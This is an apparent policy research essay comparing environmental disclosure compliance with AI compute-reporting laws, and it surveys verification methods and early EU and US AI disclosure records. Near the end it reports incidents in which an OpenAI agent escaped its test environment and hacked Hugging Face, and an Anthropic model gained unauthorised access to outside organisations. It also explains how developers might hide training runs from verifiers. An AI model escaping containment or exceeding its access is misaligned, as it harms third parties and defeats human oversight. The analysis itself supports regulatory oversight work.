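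The factories' average pollution then fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants and mostly in wastewater. The size of the effect is uncertain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group influence it. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The board was an unusually active regulator. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten, so factories had reason to fear an honest audit.

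Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Reported pollution did jump when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Better auditors corrected wrong figures but did not bring in missing reports, and for compute reporting the second result is as important as the first. About 70% of plants under the new system submitted an audit each year, compared with 74% in the first year and 64% in the second under the old system, and neither difference was statistically significant.

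### Instruments in smokestacks

The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, limits sulfur dioxide from American power stations. EPA's *Plain English Guide to the Part 75 Rule* (2009) explains that EPA caps total emissions and divides the cap into allowances of one ton each. A power station must hold at least as many allowances as the tons it emits, so hiding 1,000 tons would save it 1,000 allowances. Congress and EPA therefore require coal-fired units with generators above 25 megawatts to use continuous emissions monitoring, in which instruments in the smokestack measure the gas and transmit the results. A facility reporting to the TRI, by contrast, can estimate its emissions using a convenient emission factor.

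The plant still owns and runs the instruments, but two rules limit what it can gain from that. One requires a regular accuracy test, which compares the instrument's readings with separate measurements that testers take at the same time using an EPA method (EPA, *Monitoring Insights*, 2022). Monitors passed 98.1% of these tests between January 1995 and June 1996, according to *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data*. EPA found that errors from 2017 to 2021 were smaller than the rules allow and either stable or shrinking.

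The other rule, set out in eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, requires a unit's owner to supply a substitute figure whenever the unit burns fuel without a valid measurement. The more often a monitor has failed, the more likely the substitute is to overstate emissions (EPA, 2021). Suppose a plant emits one ton an hour all year and its monitor fails for 5% of the time, or 438 hours. If the rule fills each missing hour with two tons, the plant needs 438 extra allowances for pollution it never released. Plants respond to this incentive, and in 2020 the median monitor for each of the four main measurements supplied valid data more than 99.5% of the time.

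These figures show that the instruments work well, but they aren't quite a compliance rate. They are still far better than anything in the TRI's record, and the programme achieved them with companies that had money at stake in every ton.

A compute law could adopt the same rule on gaps without any new technology. If a developer had no usage logs for 10,000 of its chips over 30 days, the regulator could assume those chips ran at full speed the whole time. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, that would add 2.6 × 10^25 operations to the total, when the chips may have performed only about 10^25. This would give the developer a reason to keep good logs.

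### Monitors under pressure in China

The same kind of instrument has proved less trustworthy in China. From July 2014, existing coal plants had to meet a tighter limit on sulfur dioxide in their chimney gas, cut from 400 milligrams per cubic metre to 200 in most regions and to 50 in "key regions", the most polluted and populous ones. *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China* (Karplus, Zhang and Almond, 2018) compared readings from smokestack monitors at 256 plants in four provinces with sulfur dioxide measurements from a NASA satellite, which plant managers could not influence.

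A satellite sees all the sulfur dioxide above an area and cannot tell which chimney it came from. The researchers therefore concentrated on 35 relatively isolated plants that made up at least half of the generating capacity within 35 kilometres. They estimated these changes after the deadline:

| Region | New limit | Fall according to the plants' monitors | Fall according to the satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
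| Most regions | 200 mg/m³ | 32.5% | 20.8% |
| Key regions | 50 mg/m³ | 51% | About zero |

(The percentages are logarithmic changes. A 51% fall in this sense is about 40% in the ordinary one.)

A smaller fall in the satellite data is unsurprising, because other factories in the area also emit sulfur dioxide. But the satellite data showed no improvement where the monitors showed the largest, which is much harder to explain. Tampering is an obvious suspicion, though the study found no direct evidence of it. The plants in key regions certainly weren't all faking compliance, because their own monitors showed them over the new limit about half the time just after the deadline.

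Air monitors in Chinese cities provide clearer evidence because the reporting system there changed on a known date. The central government judges local officials partly on air quality, but local environmental bureaus used to collect the readings and send them in without validation. They could leave out very polluted hours or report a lower number. From 2012, cities connected their stations to a national system that sends readings to the central government in real time. The instruments for measuring PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) stayed the same.

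In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?*, Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) found that reported PM10 at 654 stations jumped by 35% when cities automated their monitoring, and stayed higher. Their earlier version (2020) gives that percentage relative to the average after automation, so the increase was roughly a half relative to the lower figures the cities had been reporting. Automating the monitors would not itself raise pollution, and satellite data showed no jump at the same time. In separate tests of 74 cities, 33 showed statistically significant signs of underreporting, which was worse in poorer and more polluted places.

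Officials then found ways to interfere with the automatic monitors. Some sprayed water near the sensors, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. In 2016 the central government responded by handing nearly all the stations to six private firms, which it chose by tender and paid directly. Cities could no longer choose or pay the people who measured their air, much as factories in the Gujarat experiment lost the same control over their auditors.

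But cities could still give those firms other work. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (Fisman, Wang and Ye, 2026) found that the probability that a city awarded a procurement contract to its own monitoring firm rose by 16.6 percentage points after the reform, from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. After such a contract, the stations reported cleaner air, satellites showed no change, and the authorities took less action against polluters near the stations. Fisman and colleagues estimate that in these cities the contracts undid between 65% and 130% of what the reform had achieved. This is weaker evidence than a randomised experiment because cities chose when to sign the contracts, but the match between the contracts, the readings and the officials' ages is hard to explain by chance.

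### Auditing an AI developer

Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, and their value will depend on how independent the auditors are. Gujarat's auditors were outside firms with state certificates, yet more than a quarter of their readings under the old system were false. Companies commonly choose and pay their own third-party auditors, as Duflo and colleagues point out. If AI developers do the same, their auditors will have the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment removed.

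With so few companies, the state could cheaply assign the auditors itself and pay them from a central pool. If an audit costs $1 million, a levy of that amount on each of ten developers would fund the pool. Rechecking a random fifth of the audits would mean only two rechecks a year, and each developer would have a one-in-three chance of going five years without one (0.8^5 = 33%). With only ten audits a year, the state could instead recheck them all.

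The Chinese contracts also suggest that an auditor should have no other business with the developer. That could be difficult to arrange, because there are few developers, and the firms that understand large training runs well enough to audit them may also hope to sell those developers security advice or model testing.

Compute figures are also harder to check a second time than pollution figures. A textile factory's wastewater is likely to be much the same ten days later, so a second team can take a fresh sample. A training run leaves only records once it ends. If the developer has deleted or altered its logs, a second auditor who repeats the calculation will reach the same wrong total. The law would therefore have to require developers to preserve the chip logs and the list of what they left out of the count.

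If the developer keeps good records, an audit could catch arithmetic mistakes, unjustified exclusions and figures that contradict the logs. The audit would reveal the model's size and much about how the developer trained it, but only to one firm bound by confidentiality. The state would need to see only the total and the auditor's opinion.

An audit would not catch a developer that wrongly believed itself exempt, because that developer would never hire an auditor. Someone else would have to notice the developer first.

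### Evidence held by other companies

When a developer rents chips, its cloud provider already records which chips it used, for how many hours and how they were connected, along with their power draw and network traffic. Providers keep these records for billing and to prevent fraud. Ansari rates monitoring through them as deployable now. President Biden's revoked executive order called on providers to report when foreign customers used their services to train large models. An equivalent rule for domestic customers could have the provider add up each customer's chip-hours and alert the regulator when the total reaches some fraction of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

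The bill sets an upper limit on the compute. Suppose a developer has rented 83 million chip-hours on chips with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, they could have performed 3 × 10^26 operations. The table shows how different reported totals would look to a regulator who has the bill:

| Reported training compute | Implied utilisation | Would the bill expose an error? |
|---|---|---|
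| 1.2 × 10^26 (the true figure) | 40% | There is none |
| 0.9 × 10^26 | 30% | No, because 30% is plausible |
| 10^25 | 3% | Probably, unless the developer can show what else the chips did |
| Nothing | 0% | Yes, the regulator would ask what the chips were for |

Cloud records are therefore useful for finding large unreported runs, but much less useful for settling disputes about runs close to the threshold. They could identify companies that should have filed, which the audits don't do. But they would also show the government how much computing every large customer does and when, which is information competitors would want.

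The records also have gaps. A developer can split a training run between two providers, so neither sees the whole run. If it trains in its own data centres, no outside provider has a record of the run. A cloud company that trains its own models would be reporting on itself.

Classifiers can help providers tell AI training from other work using signals such as power use and network traffic, and have identified training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested them against customers who try to disguise their work. Even without disguise, 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs and the classifier was wrong about 5% of each kind, it would flag nine or ten of the training runs and about 50 other jobs.

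A register of chips would cover developers that own their hardware. Each advanced chip would have an identifier, and its owners would record every sale and move until the chip was destroyed. The register would be easier to keep complete than the TRI's list of factories, because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make advanced chips (below 14 nanometres) in 2023. Ansari considers a register achievable in the near term. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites. The gaps in the EU's database of data centres also suggest that regulators should not rely on owners to register buildings.

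Timing a chip's replies could also show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within a thousandth of a second means the chip is no more than 150 kilometres away. Researchers whom Ansari cites estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost under $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and answers from another machine. The timing check would reveal only an approximate location, but the register itself would reveal each company's total capacity.

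Electricity use is the closest equivalent of a smokestack measurement. Utilities already meter data centres, and a large training run draws a lot of power for weeks. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip with cooling, 30,000 chips draw 42 megawatts, about 280 times the average draw of BLOOM, an openly released language model, during its training. Infrared images can also show the waste heat of an undeclared data centre. However, climate simulations and daily chatbot traffic use power too, and Ansari found no published estimate of how often power data would raise a false alarm. A regulator could use electricity data to find sites worth asking about, but not to count their computing operations. The meter readings would give away little about a site beyond when it was busy.

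### Meters on the chip and signed records

The most direct check would be a chip that counts its own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that do something similar, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and whoever controls the chip's firmware (its built-in software) can access them. The same problem arises when a plant controls its own smokestack monitor. Ansari judges the counters suitable for cooperative companies but the weakest option against dishonest ones.

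*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors everything going in and out. The second processor would sign its records with a secret key. Anyone could check the signature, but forging one would require the key, which would be erased if someone broke into the enclosure. The second processors in a data centre could combine their records into a single signed statement that a model took fewer than a given number of operations, without revealing the actual number.

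For a law with a compute threshold, this would give the regulator the fact it needs and keep almost everything else secret. It would also be very hard to build. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security. Chips such as the H100 already provide some of the components, since they can isolate a job and sign a statement about it. As of Ansari's April 2026 review, though, this protection did not yet work for jobs spread over several chips, and frontier training uses thousands. Ansari cites one estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would then take four more years to get enough of the new chips into use. If chipmakers began at the end of 2026, they would reach that point sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

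Signed records could start with a simpler step. Developers regularly save snapshots of a model's weights during training, and they could send the regulator a hash of each snapshot and log on the day they make them. A hash is a short fingerprint that reveals nothing useful about a file but changes if anyone alters it. If a dispute arose two years later, the regulator could check the logs against the hashes to detect any changes. China's automatic monitors had a similar benefit, since officials could no longer edit a bad day's figures before submitting them. A hash cannot, however, show that a log was true when the developer made it.

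To test that, a verifier could re-run part of the training. It would load one snapshot, train on the recorded data and see whether it arrived at the next. Suppose a run has 10,000 segments between snapshots and the records for 5% of them are false. If the verifier re-runs 60 segments at random, the probability of missing every false one is

0.95^60 ≈ 5%

The check would use 0.6% of the original compute, or about $800,000 worth for a run that cost $140 million. But a developer could hide extra training by putting all of it between two snapshots, leaving one false segment in 10,000, which a random sample would almost certainly miss. The verifier would therefore also have to select segments in which the weights changed unusually much. These methods are still at the research stage. They also require the developer to show a verifier the weights and the training data, its most valuable secrets,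 so researchers propose running the checks on a computing cluster that both sides trust.

### Compute accounting

All these methods check training that a developer has declared, or find places where undeclared training might be going on. Compute accounting connects the two. The developer lists everything its chips did, and the verifier checks that the list adds up to what the chips could have done. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the task into confirming that declared work was what the developer claims and confirming that no large amount of undeclared work took place. According to Scher and Thiergart, the data centre passes if too few chip-hours remain for a violation:

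unexplained chip-hours = total chip-hours − declared chip-hours

Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, which provide 876 million chip-hours a year:

| Use | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Running models for customers | 520 |
| Declared training runs | 160 |
| Experiments | 100 |
| Idle or under repair | 46 |
| Unexplained | 50 |
| Total | 876 |

Utilisation determines whether 50 million chip-hours are enough for a hidden run above California's threshold of 10^26 operations. If each chip has a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, those hours are enough for 7.2 × 10^25 operations at 40% utilisation and 1.08 × 10^26 at 60%. The verifier therefore needs a reliable upper limit on utilisation, and Baker and colleagues list estimating that limit among the open research problems.

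The accounts would have to be much more precise for the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation, so seven such runs would fit into the unexplained hours. To rule out even one, the developer would have to account for more than 99% of its chips' time. Factories that calculate their emissions by subtraction have the same difficulty, but compute accounting starts from better data because inspectors can count chips exactly and software can log every hour.

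The verifier must also check the entries in the list. A dishonest developer could describe a training run as idle time, but idle chips use much less electricity, so a power meter would show the difference. Calling the run customer traffic would be harder to detect. Baker and colleagues suggest fitting devices to the cables between chips to record the data the chips exchange, then checking whether it matches the declared work. The developer could also call the run an experiment, and that might be true. The European counting rules leave out exploratory research, so a developer and a regulator could agree on what every chip did and still disagree about the total for a model.

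Complete accounts would show how a company divides its chips between research, training and customers. Data centre operators have already withheld this sort of information from the EU's energy register. Researchers want machines to check the accounts and report only the result, partly to keep such information confidential.

| Method | Status | What it could catch | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
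| Annual audit | Illinois law, from 2028 | Wrong counts by developers that accept they are covered | Training records, to the auditor |
| Cloud billing records | Exist, but for commercial use | Large unreported runs | Size and timing of customers' computing |
| Chip register | Proposal, feasible soon | Computing capacity that nobody declared | Each company's total capacity |
| Electricity data | Meters exist, accuracy for this use untested | Busy sites with no declared work | When a site is busy |
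| Signed on-chip records | Parts exist, the full system is a proposal | False operation counts | Possibly only whether a run passed the threshold |
| Re-running samples | Research protocols | Training records that do not lead to the finished model | Weights and data, unless a trusted cluster protects them |
| Compute accounting | Proposal | Hidden runs | How a company uses its chips |

### Inspectors and insiders

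Most research on these methods concerns treaties, in which one government tries to catch another that is determined to cheat, so the technology looks less ready than it is for domestic law. A regulator dealing with a company can demand documents, enter buildings and question staff under threat of penalties. Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often replace technology that does not exist yet, and that many of their methods would also work for domestic rules. Ansari likewise distinguishes companies from hostile states, and argues that equipment should make tampering evident but need not prevent it altogether.

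Inspectors can already visit a data centre, count its chips, compare them with purchase records and copy the logs. They cannot watch continuously, but few companies train frontier models, and their largest clusters are hard to move between visits. Inspectors would see a lot of confidential equipment, but not necessarily any code or weights.

Employees can report things that instruments don't record, such as a meeting where managers decided to leave part of a run out of the count. Baker and colleagues' six layers of verification are on-chip features, network devices, sensors, national intelligence, whistleblower programmes and staff interviews. The last two need little preparation, but their effectiveness is uncertain because it depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A false count might involve only the few people who prepare the figure, while a hidden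 run of 10^26 operations would need many engineers and someone to approve tens of millions of chip-hours.

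## How AI developers have complied with disclosure laws so far

Most disclosure laws for AI developers are too new to have much of a compliance record. The best evidence so far comes from an EU rule requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data, because anyone can count the summaries. Developers notify the European Commission about training compute confidentially, so outsiders know much less about those notices.

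Some of what developers disclose is voluntary, and declining to sign a code of practice breaks no law. A company can fall short of a binding duty by not filing or by publishing something too vague or incomplete to be useful (thin filing).

### Notices about models above the European threshold

Since August 2025, providers have had to notify the European Commission about models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* states that the AI Office has since received information from providers and held compliance dialogues with them, but it does not name any company that sent a notification or failed to. Nobody outside the Commission can calculate what share of the required notifications were sent, because neither the number sent nor the number required is public.

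The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it is unclear whether it has done so. Without a list, the public cannot tell a developer that never notified the Commission from one that notified it on time.

The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers have signed its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of voluntary commitments that companies can use to show they comply with the Act. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* counted 29 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. Whether a company signed the code is weak evidence of whether it notified the Commission within the two-week deadline, because it can do either without the other.

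### Summaries of training data

The rule on training data covers general-purpose models of any size, with no compute threshold. Since 2 August 2025, providers that put a new model on the European market have had to publish a summary of its training content. The AI Office released a six-page template for the summary nine days before the duty began. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before the duty began, and the Commission could not impose penalties until August 2026.

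The largest developers mostly ignored the rule requiring public summaries of training content at first. In December 2025, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* criticised OpenAI, Google and Mistral for releasing GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 without meaningful summaries, although all three companies had signed the Code of Practice. An exhaustive search reported in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries published by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. OpenAI, Google and xAI still had none in March, according to the Tech Policy Press article *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*.

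The picture changed as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where Blankvoort and Pandit work, has kept counting. It published one count in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) and a later one in *GPAI Training Transparency*:

| Date of count | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Share with a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
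| 12 January 2026 | 5 | Not counted | Unknown |
| 7 August 2026 | 39 | About 20 | 66% |
| Later in 2026 | 80 | 46 | 63% |

The number of summaries doubled after August, but the share of models with a summary hardly changed. New models account for some of the growth in both the number of summaries and the number of models counted. The researchers may also have found older models that they had missed, since their later list of models without summaries includes several from 2025.

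The largest developers cannot have started so late out of ignorance, because they had helped to negotiate the Code of Practice or at least followed it closely, and some had signed it. The form was not too difficult either, since a few small providers had completed it by January. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that, according to an AI Office official in March, some smaller providers had been forthcoming, while larger ones hesitated to share information, including the mandatory summary. In Minnesota in 1991, by contrast, the facilities that failed to report to the Toxics Release Inventory tended to be small.

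The start of penalties is a more convincing explanation, and Anthropic's record fits it well. The AI Accountability Lab found no summary for six of the company's models, from Claude Opus 4.1 to Claude Sonnet 4.6, but found one for every later Claude model it lists, beginning with Opus 4.7. Anthropic apparently began publishing summaries in the spring of 2026 and did not add them for the earlier models. OpenAI's record fits less well, because the company has published a summary for GPT-5.2 but apparently not for two of the three newer GPT-5.6 models.

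Some of the missing summaries were only late. Gemini 3 Pro was on the market by December 2025 and still had no summary in early March, but the Lab has since found one.

### Counting by developer or by model

The coverage rate depends heavily on whether an analyst counts developers or models. The Lab's later lists give these totals for some of the best-known companies:

| Developer | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Grades for transparency | Grades for usefulness |
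|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | D to C+ | F to C |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C to C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ | D+ |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | C | C |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | C | D+ |
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ | C |
| xAI | 2 | 0 | C to C+ | C |
| IBM | 0 | 4 | None | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI have each published at least one summary, so coverage among these five developers is 100%. By model it is only

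23 ÷ (23 + 24) = 49%

Google accounts for 14 of the 24 missing summaries. Coverage among the other four companies is 68%. A regulator that checked only whether each company had filed something would have missed all 24 gaps.

Signing the Code of Practice does not seem to predict whether a developer published its summaries. Meta refused to sign and xAI declined the transparency chapter, yet the Lab lists no missing summaries for either. Google signed and has the most missing summaries. The comparison is crude, because Google releases far more models and each of its summaries covers a whole family of them, but it is still a reason to check the filings rather than rely on a voluntary signature.

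The Lab calls its list of missing summaries preliminary, and it could be wrong in either direction. Its researchers found some summaries only by accident, on pages far from the model's other documentation. OpenAI had put its summary on a general help page about the AI Act. Some of the summaries listed as missing may therefore exist. A model may also need no summary of its own if it is a minor variant of one that has a summary. The Lab considered this for GPT-5.6 Sol but decided to treat the most advanced models as separate.

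The count also overstates compliance in other ways. About a dozen of the 80 summaries cover older Microsoft models, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2, which were released before August 2025 and did not have to be documented until 2027. Removing 12 of them lowers the overall share from 63% to 60%. The list of missing summaries also contains no Chinese models. In August the Lab had found only one Chinese provider with a summary, MiniMax, and named Alibaba, Baidu, Xiaomi and Huawei among those that had recently released models without one. ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent have since published summaries, but the four it named appear in neither of the later lists. As with the early Toxics Release Inventory, the denominator leaves out companies that those counting have not fully examined.

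### What the summaries leave out

Most of the published summaries give little detail. Blankvoort and colleagues devised 242 questions for judging a summary, and the Lab uses the answers to grade each one on transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and on usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. No summary from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI has earned more than a C+ for transparency or a C for usefulness.

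The August review found that most providers named Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, as a source without stating which version they used, although each version contains different pages. The template asks for the domains that a company's own software collected, but no provider had listed specific websites. Some companies, including Mistral, had not identified their web crawlers, so website owners could not block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, which leaves open whether it used them for the model in question.

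Small developers, several of which have openly released models, received the best grades. Pleias, a French company, received an A+ on both measures for one of its summaries. The Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France also did well. Large companies have the staff to write equally good summaries, but they have more to lose by doing so, because copyright owners are suing several of them and a list of websites could become evidence. Reddit sued Anthropic in 2025 over the alleged copying of users' comments, and the Lab found no information about such sources in Anthropic's summaries.

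The grades are the Lab's judgements, based on its reading of the Act and the AI Office's notes, so a company with a D+ has not necessarily broken the law. Open Future, which wanted a stricter template, complains that the official one accepts broad ranges instead of exact figures. Some of the vagueness is therefore lawful, and a stricter template would reduce it even if the companies' attitude didn't change.

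It is harder to be evasive with a number than with a description. Someone with a developer's records can check a reported figure of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but there is little to check in a statement that the developer "may use" a filter. Compute notices should therefore be less vague than descriptive disclosures, provided that the Commission insists on a figure and the calculation behind it.

### The first formal requests for information

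Until August 2026 the AI Office could ask for documents but had no power to penalise a refusal. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. On 24 August, three weeks after its new powers took effect, the office sent its first formal requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative, but Mätzler's firm represents AI providers, so the description comes from the companies' side.

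Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that some developers of the most advanced models had received the requests, but would not name the companies. Other developers did not receive one because the Commission was already in close contact with them. The safety questions covered how companies prevent the theft of their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they handle outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release.

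The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered informal questions. The AI Accountability Lab's lists name 32 providers, so the Commission seems to have contacted a large part of the industry at once. By contrast, the US Food and Drug Administration has issued ten formal notices in more than five years, while thousands of clinical trials had no reported results.

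The requests may have had some effect. Three of the four Chinese providers with summaries published them after 7 August, or at least the Lab did not find them until then. But the companies may instead have been responding to the new penalties or, in some cases, documenting new models.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) later identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of information requests. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the story, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), these requests concerned two incidents from the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, which it judged insufficient.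 Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. It is also unclear whether these were the requests of 24 August or later ones.

Virkkunen did not mention training compute among the subjects. The AI Office may have been satisfied with the notifications it had, or it may have considered stolen models and hacking more urgent. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their extra duties, so the office must have its own idea of which companies those are, from notifications or its own research.

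A company that ignores a formal request can expect a second one and then a fine. The Commission can also learn about missing filings through a secure tool for whistleblowers and a separate channel for businesses that build products on other companies' models, both announced in its July press release, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). An engineer who knows that a model passed 10^25 FLOP without a notice can now tell the AI Office directly. The office will keep these reports confidential, so the public may never learn how many it receives.

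### Safety frameworks and training data in American states

California's SB 53 was easier to comply with at first, because it partly required what developers already did voluntarily. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks before the law took effect in January 2026, so the existence of these frameworks is weak evidence of how the companies respond to legal pressure. Their response to requirements they had not already chosen to meet would be better evidence.

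In February 2026, Fortune reported the first prominent allegation of a breach. OpenAI had classed its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without certain safeguards that the company's framework required at that risk level. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also act on its own over long periods.

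Critics could make this argument only because OpenAI had published both its framework and its assessment of the model, and they would have less evidence to examine if a developer disclosed less. SB 53 also requires developers to send reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risks to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has failed to submit one.

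Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has also required developers to publicly describe the datasets used to train generative AI. OpenAI and Anthropic posted documents to comply. xAI sued the state shortly before the law took effect, arguing among other things that the required disclosures would reveal trade secrets. Suing is a more open way to resist disclosure than submitting an empty form, and it could let a court decide what the law can require.

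Published descriptions are difficult to verify even when they look complete. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, describe an "enforcement gap" between what companies must disclose and what authorities can check. A model can learn from a book without ever repeating a sentence of it, so someone who questions the model cannot establish that the developer left the book out of its description. Shen and colleagues expect that complaints may have to come from consumers, data workers or suppliers who know that a description is false. A count of the documents published under AB 2013 would provide little information about misreporting.

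New York's RAISE Act has no compliance record yet because it does not apply until 1 January 2027. The state has opened its register, but a developer missing from it before that date has not broken the law. The first useful comparison will be between the companies on the register and those that publish frameworks under California's almost identical thresholds.

### Greenhouse gas figures from AI companies

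California's climate disclosure law, SB 253, applies to some of the same developers. It requires companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue to report their worldwide greenhouse gas emissions. The first reports were due in November 2026 and cover a company's direct emissions (Scope 1) and emissions from the energy it buys (Scope 2).

Three months before that deadline, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had ever disclosed its emissions, as Raimonde and Maxwell (2026) reported in *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street*. Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft already published theirs. Anthropic said it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting software company, to measure its footprint and comply. OpenAI said it was coordinating with its data centre partners. Both companies were also hiring for the work. SpaceX, which now owns the developer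 of the Grok models, did not respond to a request for comment.

It is not yet clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic met the deadline. Their preparations suggest they knew about the law and intended to file. But they had not volunteered the figures earlier, when investors had stopped asking for them. Todd Cort, who lectures on sustainability at Yale, asked what incentive a company has to discuss a risk if neither the law nor its shareholders require it.

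Even a report filed on time might omit most of a company's emissions. Both companies rent much of their computing from others and may be able to class the resulting emissions as Scope 3, which covers a company's supply chain. California does not expect to require Scope 3 figures until 2027. Suppose a developer's own offices and equipment account for 10,000 tons a year and its rented data centres for 990,000. If it classed the data centres as Scope 3, its first report would be correct and lawful while covering only 1% of the total.

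The companies that own those data centres may report the same emissions themselves, so the public total could still be right. But nobody could learn from the developer's first report how much pollution its models cause. According to Raimonde and Maxwell, accountants have not agreed on how to assign the emissions from training a model. Developers counting training compute must similarly decide which work belongs to which model, and they may also be allowed to choose the most convenient answer.

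### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes an AI disclosure duty on many ordinary employers. Those that use certain automated hiring tools must have them independently checked for bias each year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that they use such a tool. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit results from 18 (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13. The 4.6% is not directly comparable with the early Toxics Release Inventory, to which roughly two thirds of facilities reported. The Minnesota researchers and the federal auditors tried to estimate which facilities owed a report, while the students could not tell which of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers.

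Employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools. It applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, so an employer can conclude that a recruiter's final say exempts the tool. Wright and colleagues chose the term "null compliance" because the absence of an audit could mean that an employer had broken the law, had no such tool or had decided that its tool did not count. Employers also have a reason to read the law narrowly, because posting an audit that shows bias gives rejected candidates evidence for a lawsuit.

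The city did little to find out which explanation was right. A New York State Comptroller audit published in December 2025 found that the department in charge of enforcement relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one that appeared not to comply. The state's auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations.

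## Does the environmental record carry over to compute reporting?

The case for expecting poor compliance with compute reporting rests on five premises:

1. Companies often failed to comply with environmental disclosure laws.
2. Identifiable causes produced those failures.
3. The same causes are present in compute reporting.
4. Compute reporting should therefore fail in similar ways.
5. Designs that improved pollution reporting would improve compute reporting too.

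The best-supported explanation for missing pollution reports is that firms did not know the law required them, which hardly applies to the leading AI developers. But these developers have at least as much reason as factories to keep information secret and to avoid the duties that filing triggers, and their figures are at least as likely to go unchecked. The environmental record is therefore a poor guide to how many of them will file, but a better guide to how accurate their filings will be.

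### Low compliance, with exceptions

About a third of the factories required to report to the Toxics Release Inventory in its early years never did. About two thirds of the estimated number of data centres in Europe did not file in the first year of their energy reporting law, and 72% of a group of penalised American companies left the penalty out of their securities filings.

These cases may be unrepresentative, because auditors and researchers tend to study laws with compliance problems. Giles (2022), in *Next Generation Compliance*, puts compliance with the federal greenhouse gas register at 98% and with the Acid Rain Program at over 99%. Giles, who ran EPA's enforcement office from 2009 to 2017, has inside knowledge but also some stake in the agency's record. The 98% may be slightly too high, because EPA works hard to find the sites that must report, but a site that underestimates its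 emissions can still drop out unnoticed.

Giles does not think these successes are typical. For most environmental rules with national data, the rate of serious violations is 25% or more, and for many rules with large effects on health it is 50% to 70% at large facilities. Many of these rules limit pollution rather than require reports, so the rates don't apply directly to compute reporting. But they are evidence against the common belief that only small companies break environmental law. Companies with over 95% of American oil refining capacity settled with EPA over air pollution violations.

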